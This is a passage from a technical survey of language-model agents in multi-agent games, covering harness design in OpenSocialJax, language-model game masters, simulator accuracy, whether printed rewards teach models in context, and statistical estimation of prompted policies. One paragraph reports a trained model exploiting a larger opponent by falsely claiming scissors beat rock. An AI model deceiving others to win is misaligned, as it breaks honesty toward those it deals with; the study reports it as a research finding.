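*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines logged facts with notes in two games of five agents. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Each agent cleans it with an ordered pair of tools, the last two base tools it picked up. Seven of the 16 possible pairs have a cleaning effect, and the agents have to find out what each pair does. In OpenHarvest, apples regrow only near other apples, and hidden rules determine how an apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and how fast a new one grows. The first game has about 58 million possible sets of rules, and the second has about 60 million.

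An episode consists of five trials of up to 400 steps each. The positions of the agents, apples and waste reset between trials, but the map layout and hidden rules stay the same, so an agent can use in trial 2 what it learned in trial 1. Agents can't send messages or see each other's prompts, notes or scores.

At every step, the harness makes an independent call for each agent, with a fixed system prompt and one newly built message. The message includes an 11 by 11 view of the map, which covers nine cells ahead of the agent, one behind and five to each side, so turning round changes what the agent sees. There is no growing conversation. The past reaches the model only through the following parts of the message:

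| Part of the message | Written by | Survives the end of a trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the hidden rules | Harness | Yes |
| Summaries of earlier trials | Harness | Yes |
| Notes on how to play | Model | Only as a short list of lessons and plans |
| Sightings of other agents | Harness | Only in the trial summary |
| Current and previous goals | Model, with progress tracked by the harness | No |
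| Last 15 steps | Harness | No |

The model replies with one structured object containing a reason of up to 500 characters, the kind of work the agent is doing, a goal, at most one edit to the notes and an action. An edit can add, replace or delete one numbered entry. When a trial ends, the model rewrites its notes into the short list, and the harness discards the rest. If the rewrite fails, the agent starts the next trial with no notes.

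The harness does a good deal of inference for the agents. In OpenCleanup, it works out what each shot did, records the result under the pair of tools that produced it, and adds up repeated results. One printed prompt lists results for eight pairs, only one of which had any effect, turning dark green waste into a medium shade. The model doesn't have to remember the shots or compare maps from before and after, but it still has to decide which pair to try next and whether the one that worked on green waste will also work on red.

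In OpenHarvest, the harness records the reward from each kind of apple, how long emptied cells took to regrow, and how many apples were near those cells. In both games it also counts other agents' actions within view and lists what each available action would do, such as the cell a move would lead to or the waste a shot would hit. The OpenHarvest system prompt includes the rule that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial, so an agent that strips a patch has already been told the consequence.

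This design makes sense for studying strategy, because it prevents a model's poor record-keeping from obscuring its good decisions. But the same model might discover far fewer rules if it had only a raw transcript.

If a reply is invalid, the agent stays where it is for that step. In OpenHarvest, staying put leaves apples on the trees, so a model with many invalid replies could look restrained. Several models produced output in an enforced format, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow the structured format, so Guo and colleagues extracted its actions from free text. Failure rates for each model would show whether this difference in parsing matters.

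### When a language model runs the world

In all of these games, code computes the next state. That code is hard to write when agents can attempt anything they can describe, such as offering a bribe or calling a meeting. Concordia, a library from Google DeepMind, handles such cases with a game master, a language model that plays the role of the person who runs a tabletop game. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes how Concordia works.

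An agent writes an attempted action, for example "Alex makes breakfast". The game master then writes an event statement describing what happened. The event is a draw from p(· | f(z), a), where z is the game master's description of the world, f turns that description into a prompt, and a is the attempted action. The game master then updates its description and writes an observation for each agent it judges to have noticed the event. Ordinary code can track quantities such as money as "grounded variables", so that an agent can't spend more than it has.

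In the original version, agents could act "quasi-simultaneously", meaning one after another within one tick of the clock. The game master resolved one agent's action before turning to the next, so a later agent could observe the event resulting from an earlier agent's action. Designers could also run the turns concurrently, which was faster but often led to inconsistencies. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with separate engines for simultaneous, sequential and asynchronous play. This version also lets designers choose whether code or a model implements each feature of the world.

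*Doing Things with Words* (2025) gives the game master an extra component that determines which agents an action affects, and how. In the contest reported in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), the game master decides what happens, sends observations and computes scores, so an error about events can affect the rankings.

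With a game master, the model's completions determine the transition probabilities. These can change with the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the events in the game master's memory, so that memory becomes part of the true state. Even a small bias can change which action is the best response. Suppose a model decides whether one big catch empties the full pond, and it writes "low" 60% of the time instead of 50%. Against a co-player who never takes big catches from a full pond, an agent that does so earns 19.48 instead of 20.69. Restraint earns 20, so the bias makes it the best response. This happens whenever the probability of "low" is above 5/9, or about 56%.

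### How accurately models simulate

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurements of how accurately a language model updates a game's state. They recorded 76,369 transitions from 31 text games and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them, giving it the true current state, the action and, in most versions, the rules. When something in the state should have changed, GPT-4 predicted the whole next state correctly in at most 59.9% of cases. It did better on the direct effects of actions (up to 77.1%) than on changes that happen on their own, such as a cup filling under a running tap (up to 49.7%). Arithmetic caused many of the errors.

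Newer models predict more accurately when given examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested exact predictions in several text environments. In a set of simulated science experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time without examples and 73% with three. GPT-5 went from 13% to 49%, a jump large enough to suggest that many of its failures without examples were differences in wording, which an exact-match test counts as errors. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 98.6% after fine-tuning on recorded transitions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the gap between prompted and fine-tuned simulators as one of the field's most consistent findings.

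Fine-tuning doesn't always produce high accuracy, though. *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a model on the text games that GPT-4 had struggled with, and the model correctly predicted 74% of the unchanged states but only 33% of the changed ones. Overall accuracy can therefore be misleadingly high for a simulator that mostly predicts no change.

The same problem affects a more recent test in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 predicted the finances, customers and open issues of a simulated company from its past and a list of planned actions. It scored 92.7 out of 100 one step ahead and 69.5 ten steps ahead, while copying the last known values scored 90.1 and 59.2. Most of the one-step score therefore reflects how little the company changes in one step. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and current models may well do better.

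In a game, each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. For GPT-4's best figure, 0.599¹⁰ is about 0.6%. Much better simulators also run into trouble in long episodes:

| Accuracy per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right | All of 400 steps right |
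|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 2% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

This calculation assumes that any error ruins the run, which is often too pessimistic. Li and colleagues had agents attempt tasks inside the fine-tuned Qwen simulator and then replayed their actions in the real environment. In household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions the agents chose while working in the real environment. In a simulated online shop, where search results are hard to predict, the figure was 67%.

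Other errors persist. In the company simulation, Wang, Gao and colleagues planted a false fact, a loss of $5,000 a week, in the description of the current state. A model that used its own predictions as input lost 8 to 14 points of accuracy at every distance from one to ten steps ahead. A false fact irrelevant to the scores had almost no effect.

In the pond game, how long an error lasts depends on the players' policies. Suppose the game master wrongly declares a full pond low. If both agents always take small catches, the pond refills at the next step and each agent has lost 2 points. If both follow big-only-when-low, they start taking big catches, and the pond stays low until the game master makes another mistake. The log would show two agents overfishing for the rest of the episode, and their actions would not reveal that the game master's error had caused it. A few lines of code could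 catch the error by recomputing each state from the previous state and the actions. Where the rules are simple enough for that check, it makes sense to have the code update the pond and the game master only describe it.

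## What rewards written into the prompt do

After each step, the harness writes a line such as "You took a big catch and earned 3 points" into the agent's record. A reward printed this way works quite differently from one used in training, though researchers often describe the practice as reinforcement learning "in context".

In training, a formula uses the reward to change the weights. The simplest version makes an action more likely if its reward is above a baseline, such as the average reward, and less likely if it is below. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of a big catch from a full pond, starts at 0, which makes the probability 50%. A big catch earns 3 points, and the baseline is 2.5. With a step size of 0.5, the log-odds rise by 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125, and the probability becomes 53%. Swapping the rewards so that a big catch earned 2 would instead lower the probability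 to 47%, because the formula uses the rewards' numerical values and doesn't depend on what the points mean.

No such formula connects a printed reward to the next catch. The model's weights stay fixed, so "3 points" only adds a few tokens to the prompt, and those tokens change the next catch only if earlier training makes the model respond to them. The model might generate reasoning that the big catch earned more points, copy whichever catch appears next to the largest number, or be unaffected by the number.

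In the pond game as described so far, the printed reward is also redundant, because the agent could calculate it from the payoffs in the system prompt and the pond level and catch in the record. A reward adds information only when the payoffs are hidden or depend on something the agent can't see. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that isn't shown the other player's move can infer it from its own reward.

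Stating payoffs in the prompt can change how a model plays. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) compared prompts with and without a visible payoff table, and with and without a persona for each agent. When payoffs were hidden or personas were present, over 99% of the Qwen models' games ended in the Green Transition outcome. With visible payoffs and no personas, 39.6% of Qwen-7B's games and 88.6% of Qwen-32B's ended in a tragedy of the commons, which was the equilibrium. The other models did not shift substantially. These payoffs were announced in advance, and a model may respond differently to a score for its own last move.

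### Evidence that models learn from printed rewards

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that language models can do reinforcement learning without changing their weights. In their procedure, a model attempts a task, receives numerical scores, and tries again with all its earlier attempts and scores in the prompt. The researchers alternately instruct the model to produce something completely different from every earlier attempt and to get a higher score.

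One task was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 worked on 100 problems, and the same model, given a different prompt, scored each step from 0 to 3 according to whether 24 still seemed reachable. With these scores, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts. Independent attempts solved 49%, even when a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model writes comments on its earlier attempts, solved 47% and 44%.

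The method also did well in ScienceWorld, a text environment of simulated school experiments. GPT-4.1 mini's best return there averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts. But on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode solved 80% with this method and 83% with Self-Refine.

These comparisons show that the whole procedure works, but the procedure includes past attempts and instructions as well as rewards. Song and colleagues therefore removed parts of it. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero, and also when they kept only the last three attempts. A prompt that asked for a different answer each time, with no rewards, did much worse than the full method, so variety alone doesn't explain the gains. But that prompt also lacked the instruction to aim for a higher score, and setting every reward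 to zero marks every attempt as a failure. They did not test rewards that varied but were false.

Their best evidence comes from a task in which GPT-4.1 mini received only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to reproduce their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's content that the model's version recovered. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, while the version with rewards in the prompt reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. The scores give the model information about the hidden abstract, which its own guesses can't provide. The main weakness is that the measure doesn't penalise extra words, so simply writing longer abstracts would also raise the score.

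Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that draw information from earlier text. They randomly labelled past attempts with rewards of 1 or 10 and measured how much each head attended to each attempt. Of 2,048 heads, 597 attended differently depending on the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Among those 597 heads, 348 attended more to low-reward attempts and 249 to high-reward ones. The rewards therefore affect the model's internal processing, but the test doesn't show whether its answers depend on them.

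Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *PARL*, ran the missing control. GPT-4o played blackjack and two grid games with a growing record of past episodes, and in one version the rewards in that record were replaced with random ones. They reasoned that if the model played about as well with random rewards, it was relying on prior knowledge. They attribute its success at blackjack to such knowledge; there it matched or beat programs trained by standard reinforcement learning. Blackjack is therefore a poor test of learning from rewards, since a model can play well before it receives any.

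### What happens when the rewards are false

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the idea with much more thorough controls. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of Python programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. In the main experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model built a record of its own attempts on each task. The prompts gave the true rewards, flipped rewards (the best attempt labelled worst and so on), random rewards or none at all.

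All four versions did better than attempts made without a record, by nearly the same amount. On HumanEval+, true rewards beat random ones by half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5 points. On MBPP+, the difference was 2.8 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 9.8. These intervals are consistent with a modest benefit from true rewards, but it is hard to call the process reinforcement learning if the model improves almost as much when the rewards are inverted.

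The records in that experiment differed between versions, because each model run added its own attempts. Kwon and colleagues therefore also gave six models fixed sets of five attempts and changed only the rewards. In 213 of the 360 pairs of a task and a model, the model did no better with a record than without one. In 133 pairs, the model improved, but true rewards did no better than random or flipped ones. True rewards beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 pairs.

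True rewards came out on top in only 14 of the 147 improved pairs. This is weaker evidence against rewards than it looks, though it isn't evidence for them either. If rewards had no effect and the three versions never tied, true rewards would come out on top by luck in about a third of the pairs, or 49. Ties must therefore have been common, and the researchers counted them as showing no effect of reward. But if a program passes every test in all three versions, rewards have no chance to make a difference.

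Kwon and colleagues then measured how often the 9-billion-parameter model repeated an attempt exactly. Each record contained ten attempts, and the table shows how often the model repeated the worst and the best of them.

| Contents of the prompt | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
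| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, with this attempt moved to the end | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The rewards pushed the model in the right direction, but even with a low score attached, the model repeated a bad attempt more often than if it had never seen that attempt. Adding a reward changed the log-probability of the worst attempt by at most about 14% as much as showing the attempt did. This comparison depends on the attempt and the measure. Showing the best attempt raised its repetition rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true reward raised it by another 1.2.

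Moving the best attempt to the end of the record had a far larger effect than its reward did, while moving the worst one made little difference. Both moves kept the true rewards, so the high score next to the last attempt may have contributed to the larger effect, but the order of the record matters either way. In a game, the most recent step normally comes last, and an agent may repeat its last catch simply because of that position.

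Scrambling the programs in the model's record of attempts barely changed its score on MBPP+. The model scored 0.245 with its real record, 0.243 after the researchers shuffled the lines of each program, and 0.251 after they spliced programs together. Its score fell to 0.122 when the record held attempts at a different problem. A record can therefore help by showing the model what kind of answer the task calls for, even if the model doesn't learn from it which answers worked.

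Two of their results are more favourable to rewards. When the researchers replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words from "failure" to "success", flipping the labels did make the model perform worse. On the programming problems, a record of the highest-scoring attempts worked better than one of the lowest-scoring. A harness can select the highest-scoring attempts itself, so rewards can improve play even if the model never reads them.

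### How the findings fit together

Song and Kwon both found that models do better with past attempts in the prompt and that models register the rewards. Kwon's controls show that the rewards account for little of the gain when small models write code. The question remains open for the larger models that Song tested, but the abstracts task is a good reason to think that rewards sometimes matter. A guess at an unseen abstract is much less informative without its score, whereas a failed program often contains most of a correct one and so is useful even with a false score.

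Games with other players differ even more from Kwon's tests, which covered only single-agent tasks and used raw records without reflections or extracted lessons. The tests also used small or mid-sized models, and the ScienceWorld prompt required an action with no explanation. A current leading model that reasons at length would probably notice that one action gives a reward of 3 and another a reward of 2, but researchers would have to test whether it uses that pattern well over many steps. They would also have to test whether gains across OpenSocialJax trials come from the scores, since the harness's notes on the hidden rules could produce them instead.

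More feedback can also make play worse. *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025) tested two models on walking to a goal on a grid described in text. Each row of the table adds something to the prompt in the row above, and the figures are the share of 100 episodes in which the model reached the goal within 100 steps.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, 5 by 5 grid | Llama 3.1 8B, 16 by 16 grid | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 5 by 5 grid |
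|---|---|---|---|
| Task and current state | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| + instructions for reasoning | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| + last move and its effect | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| + last reward | 93% | 63% | 63% |
| + total reward so far | 95% | 79% | 61% |
| + model's summary of its own policy | 33% | 0% | 88% |
| Random moves instead of a model | 44% | 11% | 44% |

With all the feedback in the prompt, Llama did worse than random moves on both grids. Its performance collapsed when the prompt included the policy summary, and adding only the summary to the basic prompt reduced success to 0%. A model that writes "keep moving forward" and rereads it at every step may keep walking into a wall. Rewards weren't the main cause, since Llama still succeeded 95% of the time on the small grid with both kinds of reward in the prompt.

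This environment also gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode. The reward lines in the prompts therefore contained only zeros, and no model could have learned anything from them. The study shows that extra text can distract a player, but only for models that were small and old even when the paper appeared. A leading model of late 2026 is unlikely to lose its way on an empty 5 by 5 grid. The practical lesson is to test each addition to the prompt separately.

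A harness can also report something other than the raw reward. In the routing games of *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, agents chose between congested routes and were shown either their payoffs or their regret, which is how much higher their payoff would have been with the best available choice. Agents switched routes less and played closer to equilibrium when they were shown regret. In the pond game, one-step regret would encourage overfishing at every step because it leaves out the catch's effect on the pond. A small catch would always have a regret of 1 and a big catch a regret of 0, whether the pond is full or low.

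### A reward test for the pond

Kwon's controls also apply to the pond game, with a few changes. The system prompt must omit the payoffs, since stating them makes the rewards redundant. It should also omit the names "big" and "small", because they suggest which catch has the higher payoff. The prompt can instead offer a red net and a blue net, with the harness randomly choosing which one makes the big catch in each record. The prompt can still include the rules about how the two nets change the pond.

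The co-player should be a fixed program, such as one that always takes small catches. If it were another model, any change in the agent's play could alter its replies, and small differences between versions could grow over the episode. The co-player's catches should stay in the record in every version, so that removing the rewards removes nothing else.

The harness first generates a set of records with random catches, so that both nets appear at both pond levels. It then makes four versions of each record:

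- **True:** the rewards are those of the original game.
- **Flipped:** the two nets swap rewards at each level, so that a big catch earns 2 from a full pond and 0 from a low one, while a small catch earns 3 and 1.
- **Shuffled:** the harness mixes up the rewards among steps with the same pond level.
- **Removed:** the record contains no rewards.

The swaps need to stay within each level so that the test doesn't mix up the agent's choice of net with its view of the pond. Kwon's formula for flipping subtracts each reward from the sum of the highest and lowest. It would turn 3 into 0 and 0 into 3, making a low pond look more valuable than a full one.

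The harness gives the model one version and prompts it for the next catch. Against a co-player who always takes small catches, the best response under the true rewards is a big catch from a full pond and a small one from a low pond. Under the flipped rewards, a small catch is best at both levels because it earns a higher reward and protects the pond. A model that uses the rewards should change its play at the full pond when they flip. If it plays the same way in all four versions, the rewards aren't affecting its choice.

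The low-pond state helps distinguish planning from simply choosing the action with the larger printed reward. When the prompt gives the true rewards, it lists 1 for the big catch and 0 for the small catch, but only the small catch lets the pond refill. A model that compares only these numbers will take the big catch.

The test needs nearly 400 independent replies per version to have the usual 80% power to detect a change from 50% to 60% in the share of big catches. The researcher should spread these replies over many records, because 400 replies to one record show only how the model reacts to that record. Half the records should end with one net and half with the other, because the last attempt strongly influenced Kwon's model. A second stage can run whole episodes in the four versions, scoring them all by the true payoffs. If the agent's earnings rise equally in all four, something other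 than the written rewards caused the increase.

### Training the weights on game rewards

Rewards change play more dependably when researchers use them to train the model's weights. Piche and colleagues did this with two copies of a model playing each other. They ran groups of games with the same random seed and compared each game's return with the average of the others in its group. Training made actions followed by above-average returns more likely. Models trained this way for their own rewards became greedy.

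To prevent this, the researchers used a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual play. Standard training weights agent 1's action at step t by its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ × (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …),

where A²ₜ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and an action would help the other agent by 1. If agent 1 did worse than usual by 1 on the previous step, and as usual before that, the extra term is 0.9 × 1 × (0.9 × −1) = −0.81, so training discourages the helpful action. If agent 1 did better by 1, the term is +0.81. Over many games, this teaches the model to return favours and punish greed.

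In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the extra term earned 2.96 points per round against itself, compared with 1.0 when the researchers set β to zero. They also designed a negotiation game in which two players split coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them. Each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the two hands determine who values the coins more. The players exchange messages before proposing a split. Greedily trained agents earned 27.5 per round against each other, while agents trained with the extra term earned 41.6. When the two types played each other, the agents trained with the extra term earned slightly less than the greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0. Agents trained to maximise the pair's total earned the most when playing each other, at 49.9, but only 17.5 against greedy agents.

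Training can also teach a model to exploit weaknesses in a fixed opponent. A small model trained for its own reward learned to do this against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the split. The same kind of learner learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed output.

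Trained models need reward controls as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines models that improve even when their training rewards are random. Two saved versions of OLMo-2, trained on identical outputs with identical random rewards, got different results. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that the rewards taught the model anything. Piche's comparison with β set to zero is more convincing, because it changes only the training signal and play changes completely.

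The game's outcome may also be too weak a signal by itself. In *Strat-Reasoner*, He, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three small games and added a score for predicting the other player's reasoning and moves. In MiniHanabi, a cooperative card game, the model's normalised score rose from 58.5 to 80.2, but when trained without the prediction score, it did no better than the baseline methods. In Kuhn poker, moving first against an equilibrium program, the model's score rose from 70.7 to 94.0. The poker result doesn't show that the trained model is hard to exploit, because many exploitable policies do just as well against an equilibrium opponent.

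Training fails if the untrained model never earns a reward. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) found this with models of 2 to 4 billion parameters in three spatial games. One was Cleanup, a seven-agent game in which apples depend on a clean river, as in OpenCleanup. An untrained Qwen3-4B fired its cleaning beam on 95.8% of its moves but never turned to face the dirt. Every game scored zero, so none was better than average, and training on these basic moves only raised the share of moves spent firing the beam to 98.4%.

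Mao and Perrault then replaced the basic moves with a menu of feasible tasks, such as "clean dirt" at a given spot, and had ordinary code carry out the chosen task. They also gave each agent an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the shared model. They trained all agents on the team's total reward.

| Qwen3-4B set-up | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (soups delivered) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
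|---|---|---|---|
| Basic moves, trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu, untrained | 0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| Menu, trained with one shared adapter | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90.4 |
| Menu, trained with an adapter per agent | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |

In Commons Harvest, most of the score came from the menu, but training changed how the agents got their apples. A stripped patch stays bare, as in OpenHarvest, and the untrained agents destroyed all six patches by about step 200. The trained agents still had about 2.5 patches on average at step 400. In Cleanup, separate adapters let some agents specialise in cleaning and others in eating, a division that a shared adapter could not sustain.

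The Overcooked score was misleading in the other direction. One cook did nearly all the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time, and each could deliver soups when run alone. In a different kitchen, where neither cook could reach everything needed for a soup, the trained pair delivered 7.6 soups per game, and neither cook delivered any alone.

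## What policy the replies define and how to estimate it

The model's weights and the harness's rules for building prompts and reading replies stay fixed during play, whether or not the model was trained on the game. Together they define a policy, because they give each action a probability after every possible history.

Let h be a history, x(h) the prompt that the harness builds from it, and p(y | x) the probability that the model returns completion y to prompt x. The probability of action a after history h is

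π(a | h) = Σ p(y | x(h)), summed over every completion y that the harness reads as a.

There are too many possible completions to compute this sum, but each call draws one sample from the distribution it defines. The rules for handling unreadable replies also affect the action probabilities. If the harness repeats the prompt until it can read the reply, the sum has to be divided by the total probability of readable replies. If it uses a default action instead, that action gains the total probability of unreadable replies.

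In a prompt chain, the sum also runs over the intermediate texts. If the model writes some reasoning r before the harness asks for an action, then

π(a | h) = Σ p(r | x(h)) × p(a | x(h), r), summed over every possible r,

where p(a | x(h), r) is the total probability of the replies that the harness reads as a once r is in the prompt. For example, 60% of a model's reasoning at a full pond might favour protecting the pond and lead to a big catch 2% of the time. Another 30% might favour grabbing the fish and lead to a big catch 99% of the time, and the last 10% might reach no conclusion and lead to one half the time. The probability of a big catch is then 0.012 + 0.297 + 0.05, or about 36%, although in nine runs out of ten the reasoning all but settles the action.

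If the model keeps private notes, the history no longer determines the prompt. For example, a model might write itself a note before step 1, "protect the pond" half the time and "take what I can" the other half, and follow it for the whole episode. The probability of a big catch is 50% at step 1, but zero after a small catch, because only the protective note leads to a small catch. Computing the policy therefore requires weighting each possible note by its probability given what the agent has done so far. If a researcher recreates the history after a small catch but leaves out the note, the model will write a new one each time, and the researcher will measure 50% instead of zero.

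### Whose policy it is

The formula contains the model, the prompt-building rule and the parser, and p also depends on the temperature and the amount of reasoning allowed, so the policy is a property of all of these together. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) reflect this in their notation by writing the policy as dependent on the interaction history and on the prompts, which they try to improve.

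The policy is generally not Markov, because x(h) usually includes a record of past steps. Under the same policy, a model might take a small catch from a full pond 90% of the time at step 2 but 30% of the time at step 8, because the history is longer.

That matters when treating such a model as part of a co-player's environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this treatment is correct while the other agents are frozen but fails when all agents are learning at once. A prompted model's weights are frozen, but it may learn in context, so the environment's rules will seem to change over time for a co-player that tracks only the pond's level. The rules stay fixed if the co-player counts the model's whole record, including its notes, as part of the state.

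### How little one run reveals

In a ten-round game with two players and two actions each, there is one possible history before round 1, four before round 2, 16 before round 3, and so on, up to 262,144 before round 10, for a total of 349,525. A full description of one player's policy needs a probability for each history, but one run samples a single action at each of only ten histories. Even 1,000 runs visit at most 9,001 different histories, or 2.6%, and usually far fewer because play tends to follow the same few paths.

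Researchers therefore assume that the policy depends on only a few features of the history. Affonso reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time when its co-player had cooperated in the previous round and 4.5% of the time when its co-player had defected, and describes this as close to tit-for-tat. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash were 83.6% and 0.3%, and Affonso compares it to a player that never forgives.

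These two rates can't distinguish tit-for-tat from permanent punishment, though. Both strategies defect right after the co-player defects. They differ only when the co-player has gone back to cooperating, and the first rate combines those rounds with rounds of unbroken cooperation. It also includes the last round, so a model that always returned cooperation in rounds 2 to 9 and always defected in round 10 would score only 89%, even if its co-player cooperated throughout.

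### Freezing a history and asking again

To estimate the policy at a history h, one can build exactly the prompt that the harness would have built and send it many times in separate calls. The share of replies that choose action a estimates π(a | h). A history with a single defection three rounds ago and cooperation ever since would distinguish tit-for-tat from permanent punishment.

The same approach works for the three pairs of pond agents with identical logs, because a researcher can write the histories at which their policies differ.

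| Frozen history | Always small | Big only when low | Threat of big catches forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pond, only small catches so far | Small | Small | Small |
| Full pond, co-player just took a big catch | Small | Small | Big |
| Pond low at the start, no catches yet | Small | Big | Small |
| Pond low after co-player's big catch | Small | Big | Big |

The two middle rows are enough to distinguish all three policies. They require 40 calls each, and the total of 80 is the same as for one ten-step episode with reasoning, messages and reflection.

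If all 40 replies choose the small catch, the probability of a big one could still be as high as 7.2%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, because an action with that probability would fail to appear in 40 draws 5% of the time (0.928⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). The bound is 26% with 10 identical replies, 3.0% with 100, and 1.0% with 300. Even a 7.2% chance matters over a long game. An agent that took an unprovoked big catch with that probability at each step would do so at least once in 53% of ten-step episodes, and a co-player that punishes forever would start punishing after the first one.

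The estimate is much less precise when the replies are divided. If 40 replies split evenly between two catches, the 95% interval for each runs from about 35% to 65%, and narrowing it to plus or minus five points takes nearly 400 calls. Such a split does not by itself show deliberate random play.

A frozen history must contain everything the harness would have included. A plain list of catches is easy to write by hand. If the prompts include the model's notes or earlier replies, it is better to copy the text from real runs and branch from there, using several runs for each history because the notes will differ between runs. Some providers also retain hidden reasoning between calls, which a handwritten history will lack.

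### Why rounds are not independent data

Counting one player's choices in forty ordinary games of ten rounds gives 400 choices, but they provide less information than 400 independent choices would, because choices in the same game resemble each other. If somebody defects in round 2 and the players then punish each other until the end, the choices in the last eight rounds mostly follow from that defection.

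The standard correction divides the number of choices by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rounds per game and ρ is the correlation between two choices in the same game. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 400 choices carry about as much information as 73 independent ones. For a cooperation rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to more than 11.

Making the games longer hardly improves the estimate. With the same correlation, 40 games of 100 rounds give about as much information as 79 independent choices, while 80 games of ten rounds give as much as 145. Real correlations are rarely constant, because neighbouring rounds usually resemble each other more than distant ones. A safer way to get a margin of error is therefore to resample whole games from the data and see how much the rate varies.

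Affonso's data set contains 826,990 decisions, but they come from 51,906 trials. For the cooperation rates, Affonso gives sample sizes in trials (56 to 616 per model), which are a better unit than decisions.

Even a precise rate is an average over the histories the players reached, which depend partly on the co-players. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and 57% of the time in round 10. Its two conditional rates would produce that 57% if about 59% of its co-players had cooperated in round 9, which is plausible for a group that included programs that always defect. The decline may therefore be weak evidence of how the model itself treats the final round. Its choice to keep rewarding cooperation in that round, when no later play could be affected, does need explaining, since Gemini 3 Pro did not do the same.

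### Changing the model

With similar prompts, Affonso found very different cooperation rates between providers and between generations of models from the same provider. The rate for OpenAI's "mini" models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3.

These comparisons are fairly well controlled because all six models played each other as well as fixed programs, but they are still easy to overstate. Affonso writes that someone upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would meet a model that "defects 33 times more frequently", but the defection rate less than doubled, from 49.7% to 93.7%.

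The gap among Anthropic's models is harder to interpret. The two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and the four larger models about 70%, and Affonso suggests that cooperation grows with capability. But the Haiku models also played other language models, while the larger ones faced only fixed programs. If a model mostly copies its co-player's last move, the difference in co-players could produce much of that gap. To separate the two explanations, one could give both groups the same frozen histories.

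### Changing the prompt or the harness

Fernandes and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed its prompts. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, carried out tasks in BabyAI, a single-agent grid world. At each step, one call described the scene and another chose the action. Only a short written plan passed to the next step. After a batch of episodes, the model analysed what went wrong and proposed a change to one of the prompts. The researchers kept the change only if it raised the score on both that batch and a separate set of episodes.

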